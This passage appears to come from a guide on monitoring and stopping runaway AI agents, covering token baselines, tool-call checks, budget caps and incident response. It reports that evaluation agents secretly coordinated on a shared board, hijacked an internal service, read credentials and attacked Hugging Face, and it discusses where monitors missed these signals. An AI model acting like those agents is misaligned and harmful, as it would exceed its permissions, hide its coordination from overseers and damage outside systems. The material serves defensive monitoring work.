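A 3σ rule won't detect any of these. Even CUSUM would miss the loop, because its allowance for the busy hour was 0.3 million tokens, 60 times what the loop adds. An operator could lower the allowance, but then ordinary variation would set off the alarm long before the loop did.

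Over a year, the loop would use about 44 million tokens, less than half of a normal weekday's usage, and pay out $87,600 in refunds. A count of sessions per customer might reveal it, since few customers start 24 sessions a day. A rule against refunding the same order twice would stop it after an hour.

### Many agents that each look normal

Per-session limits can miss a problem even when the total across sessions is far from normal. Suppose the support agent may give any customer a voucher of up to $20, and a new prompt makes it give everyone $5. Every session is within its limit, but the shop now gives away $10,000 a weekday. Total token use stays about the same, so the operator has to count vouchers to catch the problem.

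The ExploitGym agents did something similar on a much larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

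The 1,200 agents averaged about 58 messages and files each over five days, which could easily go unnoticed among the other steps of such long sessions. A fleet total might not have shown much either, since these agents were at most 6% of the fleet. But the board received an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, when the expected number was zero.

METR later reconstructed the hourly rate of messages on the board. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and together sent over a thousand messages. The rate peaked on 11 July, the day the attack began. A chart of it could have given two or three days' warning, but only if somebody had known the board existed. Monitoring therefore needs to count activity on every service that agents share, as well as the activity of each agent.

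### The signals before and after the Hugging Face attack

The attack itself lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI describes several signals that came before and after it, all during internal evaluations and not in products that customers use:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Volume or kind of action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines to see which ones answer | Kind | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
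| 4 July | An internal package service, which supplies agents with software, failed under sustained heavy use by agents | Volume | An alert on 5 July led to an investigation, which found that someone had gained administrator control of the service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Neither | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
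| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual identity-related calls by accounts belonging to the package service | Kind | OpenAI investigated, found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, and stopped the evaluations |

The port sweep was a good signal that led to the wrong decision. It came two weeks before the attack, and the responders who investigated it found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages. In a test of hacking skill, a port sweep may have looked like part of the task. Sommer and Paxson's problem applies here too, because the tool could report what had happened but not whether it was acceptable in that test.

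The failure of the package service was the only signal that was clearly about volume. It came eight days after agents first gained administrator access, and only because the load was heavy enough to break the service. Automatic scaling might have prevented the failure and hidden the signal.

Still, the outage was more useful for detection than the port sweep, because someone had to repair the service, and the people who did so discovered the intrusion. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with some restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the messages between agents were. By 8 July, agents were communicating through the rebuilt service.

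The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The discovery therefore depended partly on luck, because OpenAI looked in the right place only after agents had done something else suspicious.

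The table separates volume from kind too sharply. A tool that detects port sweeps has to count contacts, and the alert on identity-related calls may also have used a count. These narrow counts are useful because, like the count of internet connections from a closed test, they are normally at or near zero.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research runs. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system on an incident it already understands. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again decided to let the run continue, so OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. It is also adding volume checks to the network connections it still permits.

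### Checks on what the agent does

Security researchers looked at more than volume long before there were AI agents. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) found that short sequences of the requests programs make to the operating system separated normal from abnormal behaviour well in several common programs. They learned the normal sequences in two ways, by putting a program through as many of its normal uses as possible and by recording it in live use.

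An agent's tool calls, taken from test suites and production traces, could serve the same purpose. If the support agent always looks up an order and checks the refund rules before it pays, a session that starts with a refund would be a new sequence, even if it used few tokens. The method would probably raise more false alarms with agents than with conventional programs, because a model can reach the same result through many different sequences of calls. It would also miss a refund to the wrong customer if the calls came in the usual order.

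#### Comparing the plan with the actions

Another option is to compare what an agent does with what it planned to do. Toruk's monitoring platform records the tools an agent intends to use in a session and then compares them with the tools it actually calls. Suppose the support agent deals with a double charge as follows:

| | Tools |
|---|---|
| Planned | Order lookup, refund rules, refund |
| Called | Order lookup, refund rules, customer-list export |
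| In both | Order lookup, refund rules |
| Called but not planned | Customer-list export |
| Planned but not called | Refund |

The export stands out even if the session has exactly 10 calls. A missing tool call can matter too, for instance if the agent tells the customer it has paid a refund but never called the refund tool.

Unlike volume monitoring, this comparison misses a loop that uses only planned tools, such as an agent looking up the same order 123 times. It also relies on the agent's own plan. If a malicious message has already persuaded the agent to export the customer list when it writes the plan, the export will be in the plan. The comparison can flag harmless sessions too, because agents often have good reasons to change course, such as a tool that doesn't work. Toruk's published results cover models' accuracy and token use, so they don't show how many harmful sessions the comparison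 would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

#### Rules on kinds of action

Operators can write down in advance what the agent may do, so that they don't have to depend on its plan. Toruk's platform lets them allow, block or set alerts for particular tools and web hosts. It also flags any host whose name is within two characters of a trusted one, since it may be an imitation. The support agent never needs to export the customer list, so a single attempt would justify an alert, even without a baseline.

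A list of permitted tools can't prevent the misuse of a permitted tool. Many coding agents routinely propose changes to public software projects, and the agent in AISI's test did harm through what it proposed. The operator can add rules about the details of an action, such as requiring that a refunded order belong to the customer who wrote in. Another model can check actions that are harder to put into rules. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs special permission before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Those sessions were all known to be bad, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

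#### Reading the traces

Reading a trace is the most thorough check because it can reveal harm that nobody thought to write a rule against. After the Tor alert, AISI found the full set of 19 actions by reviewing all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

The cost of reviewing sessions depends on their length. METR estimates that its investigation of about 1,300 transcripts and the message board used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript if the whole sum is divided among the transcripts. Even so, the investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis. A support session of 10 calls would be far cheaper to review, but the operator would still have to choose which sessions to read.

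Random sampling would work for problems as common as AISI's. With 10 bad runs among 122, a reviewer who read 20 at random would have an 85% chance of seeing at least one bad run. But a random sample of a weekday's sessions would almost certainly miss a single wrong refund or a single runaway. The rule that an order must belong to the customer would catch the wrong refund before it was paid.

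## From alert to intervention

Detecting a runaway agent saves nothing until a person or a program stops it. If the agent spends at a steady rate, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = \text{rate of spending} \times (\text{time to detect} + \text{time to respond})$$

The accounting agent that Help Net Security described spent about $50,000 in under an hour. At $50,000 an hour, the loss depends on the response as follows:

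| Response | Time to detect | Time to respond | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program stops the agent | 5 minutes | None | About $4,200 |
| A person answers an alert | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $12,500 |
| A person reads the bill | 1 day | None | Up to $1.2 million |

The last figure assumes that no quota, payment limit or other control intervenes. It is high but possible, since the thief in Help Net Security's other report ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours.

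Operators can avoid most of the billing delay by setting alerts on calls instead of dollars. Amazon's logs record a call to a model within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). In one case InfoQ discusses, the entire $14,000 bill accrued in the hours before a block could take effect.

The formula underestimates the cost of delay when a loop gets more expensive as it runs. If a stuck support session makes a call every 30 seconds and its context keeps growing, it uses 0.33 million tokens in the first 15 minutes and 1.2 million in the first 30, so doubling the delay uses 3.6 times as many tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, though, 1.2 million tokens cost $3.60, which is too little to justify waking someone.

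Monetary cost doesn't capture the harm from actions that can't be undone. If the support agent emailed two customers' addresses a minute to strangers, a 15-minute response time would allow 30 disclosures at a negligible token cost. A faster alert would reduce that number, but preventing the first disclosure requires a check before the email is sent, such as a rule about recipients or a person's approval.

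### Limits and breakers

Operators can choose from several controls, which differ in what they measure and in how much harm they do when they trigger wrongly:

| Control | What it measures | What it misses | What a wrong trigger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Any value outside its baseline | Runaways that stay inside the baseline, and any alert nobody reads | Wastes someone's time |
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens in a given time | Slow loops | Delays or refuses customers at busy times |
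| Budget cap | Total tokens or dollars for a session, agent or key | Harm that costs little | Cuts off a long, useful task, perhaps just before it finishes |
| Loop breaker | Repeated calls, or levels of sub-agents | Loops in which each call differs | Stops an agent that is checking whether a job has finished |
| Full stop | Nothing, because a person or another rule triggers it | A thief whose stolen key still works | Leaves every customer without the agent |

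A rate limit restricts how fast an agent works, not how long it runs, so it doesn't stop a slow loop. In the SD Times example of a weekend of retries, the agent sent the same document about once every 3.6 minutes. A normal support session makes a call every 30 seconds, about seven times as often. Any rate limit strict enough to block the loop would block normal sessions too.

A budget cap stops the slow loop because it tracks total spending. Each retry in the example costs $1.58, so a cap of $100 per document would stop the agent after 63 retries, or almost four hours. A loop breaker that triggers on the third identical call would stop it after about seven minutes, at a cost of $4.74. But if the agent reworded each request slightly, the breaker would not trigger and only the cap would stop the agent, so it makes sense to use both.

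A cap on the whole agent would block customers' requests along with the loop, much as a tight quota does. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team, together with circuit breakers, according to TechRadar. Forcepoint also warns that security teams rarely watch the bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work, so both may miss a runaway agent.

There is little evidence on which control works best. The protected agent in Forcepoint's simulated attack had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker together, according to SC Media. The simulation therefore can't show which of them protected the agent, or whether one would have been enough.

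### What to do when an alert arrives

Suppose an alert reports that the support agent used 5 million tokens in the hour from 02:00, instead of the expected 0.25 million. The person on call could work through these steps:

1. **Confirm the measurement.** Compare the provider's total with the shop's own count, and look for duplicate response identifiers. If only the provider's figure has risen, check for a stolen key.
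2. **Find the agent and the session.** Sort the hour's sessions by tokens, and count sessions per customer. One enormous session suggests a loop, while 30 sessions from one customer suggest an exchange with an automatic reply.
3. **Check demand and releases.** Count the distinct customers and look up recent software changes and planned events. The explanation has to be big enough. If 40 extra customers wrote in, they would account for 2 million tokens and leave 2.75 million unexplained.
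4. **Read a sample trace.** Start with the latest calls of the largest session, and read an ordinary session for comparison. Check whether the last ten calls produced anything new, and list any payments, messages or deletions that someone may have to put right.
5. **Throttle, pause or clear.** Throttle the agent if the work is legitimate but exceeds what the shop can afford or serve. Pause the session if its calls achieve nothing. Clear the alert if the explanation accounts for the whole rise, and record the cause.

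This order suits a loop that costs a few dollars an hour. At the accounting agent's rate, ten minutes of investigation would cost about $8,300, so the operator should pause the agent before investigating.

The agent's program has to save the conversation so that the session can resume after a pause. Where it can, it should also let the current tool call finish before pausing. If it interrupts a refund halfway, it may be unclear whether the customer has received the money, and a retry could pay her twice.

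AWS recommends sending performance anomalies to an automated investigation, sending behavioural anomalies to a human reviewer and escalating security anomalies immediately. It warns that treating all alerts as equally urgent makes teams ignore the important ones.

A jump in token use is hard to classify under this scheme. AWS gives response time and error rate as examples of performance measures, and choice of tools as a behavioural one. A loop could affect all of these, and a stolen key, which the security team should handle, may at first show up only as a high token count. The operator could send all token alerts to an automated investigation that passes cases on, but should escalate immediately if the spending rate is high, whatever the type of anomaly.

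### Stopping an agent completely

Killing the agent's process may not be enough. In AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, the company warns that someone, or some program, could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. It recommends an automated sequence for serious cases:

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations, so that investigators have evidence.
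2. Revoke the agent's credentials by attaching a rule that denies every action.
3. Notify the systems that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

Each minute spent saving evidence before revoking the credentials costs $833 at the accounting agent's rate. If an agent is sending out private data, it may be better to revoke its access first, even though some evidence could be lost. AWS also recommends testing the procedure every quarter and requiring more than one person to approve a restart.

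A full stop is excessive for most loops. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares a full stop to closing an assembly plant because one machine is faulty. He says a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop that wastes tokens than carrying out a cyberattack. JetStream sells software that isolates and restarts individual agents, so he has a commercial reason to prefer that approach. The comparison still holds for the support agent, which handles 200 sessions in a busy hour.

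### Who bears the burden of proof

If the person on call can't explain an alert, the agent either keeps running until somebody shows that it has run away or stops until somebody shows that it hasn't, depending on the default.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, describes how an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw unusual positions building up, but their monitoring tool couldn't stop the orders. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and one of their fixes spread the fault to seven more servers. In about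 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, on which Knight lost over $460 million. The regulator concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on disconnection. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings and, as the SEC (2013) announced, paid $12 million.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to an alert system for research and security staff. The most severe alerts reach someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the flagged activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

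The 30 minutes come on top of OpenAI's separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so the two together allow up to an hour before a pause. That would be far too slow for a bill growing by $50,000 an hour, but OpenAI designed the rule for misbehaving models rather than for spending.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity inside the company's own systems, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a service that stores credentials, took control of a server and created an administrator account. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come before all three and could have prevented them.

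However, responders can't pause activity they haven't identified, and they only later connected the alert to the hacking tests. A strict deadline is therefore of little use if the operator can't quickly find the agents responsible. OpenAI is developing tools to stop evaluations for a particular agent, task or type of work, which should help.

The meaning of "false positive" also allows the earlier mistake to happen again. On 27 June, on-call staff may have considered a port sweep normal in a hacking test. A responder who thought the same could still clear the alert within 30 minutes.

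#### What a wrong pause costs

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss per hour if a runaway agent continues, and C the cost per hour of pausing legitimate work. Pausing is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected cost:

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose a loop in the support agent uses 5 million tokens an hour, which costs $15 at $3 per million. Suppose also that each customer left without help costs the shop $5, and that pausing the accounting agent delays work worth $1,000 an hour:

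| What the operator pauses | C | L | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One support session | $5 | $15 | 25% |
| The whole support agent in a busy hour | $1,000 | $15 | 98.5% |
| The accounting agent | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% |

Among the 500 agents in the earlier example, only 1.4% of the alerts from a 3σ limit were real, which isn't enough to justify any of these pauses. Of the alerts that remained after an automatic check, about 20% were real, which would justify pausing the accounting agent but not a support session. An alert about a session that keeps repeating the same call is probably much more reliable than either of these kinds of alert, and could justify pausing that session at once.

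Operators can lower C in advance. AWS recommends having fallback systems and staff for critical work while agents are offline. If passing a paused customer to an employee reduced C from $5 to $1, the shop could pause a session when p is above about 6% instead of 25%.

The calculation supports OpenAI's rule in the setting OpenAI wrote it for. Pausing a research run wastes computing time and delays researchers, but no customer is waiting for an answer, and a mistake could let agents into another company's systems. The rule would be a bad fit for the whole support agent, because one unexplained alert could leave hundreds of customers without help. The shop could apply it to individual sessions and require stronger evidence before stopping the whole agent.

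The formula is less useful when L is hard to express in dollars, as with leaked addresses. A company may reasonably decide that certain actions, such as exporting the customer list, always justify a pause. It should keep such actions few, because responders who have to clear 65 alerts a day within 30 minutes each will either pause most of the company's agents or stop checking properly.

### How many organisations can stop an agent quickly

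AWS's *Appendix A* rates the absence of automatic cost cut-offs as a high risk. In Cognizant's survey, only 32% of organisations had loop breakers, the least common safeguard. The rest may still have some protection, because a budget cap or a call limit would also end a loop, though usually later.

Only 46% had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person steps in. The rest may have done so for their riskiest workflows, which would matter more than covering a larger number of harmless ones.

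In a WanAware survey cited by IT Brew, about 90% of IT leaders were confident that they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could work out such an agent's effects within minutes. An operator can pause an agent before knowing what it has done, but the lower figure suggests that most would struggle to decide within minutes whether a pause was worth the disruption.

Other surveys report longer response times than those in the loss calculation. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. In a survey discussed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 58% said detection and response took five hours or longer. At the accounting agent's rate, five hours would cost $250,000.

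Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy and benefit if other companies appear unprepared. Cognizant promotes a product for controlling AI costs, and WanAware sells monitoring software. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates carried out the survey of out-of-scope actions for Cequence, which sells protection against rogue agents. The respondents were also estimating their own abilities, and those who have never had to stop an agent may not know how long it would take. A company can find out by starting a harmless loop in a test session, without warning the staff on call, and timing how long they take to stop it.
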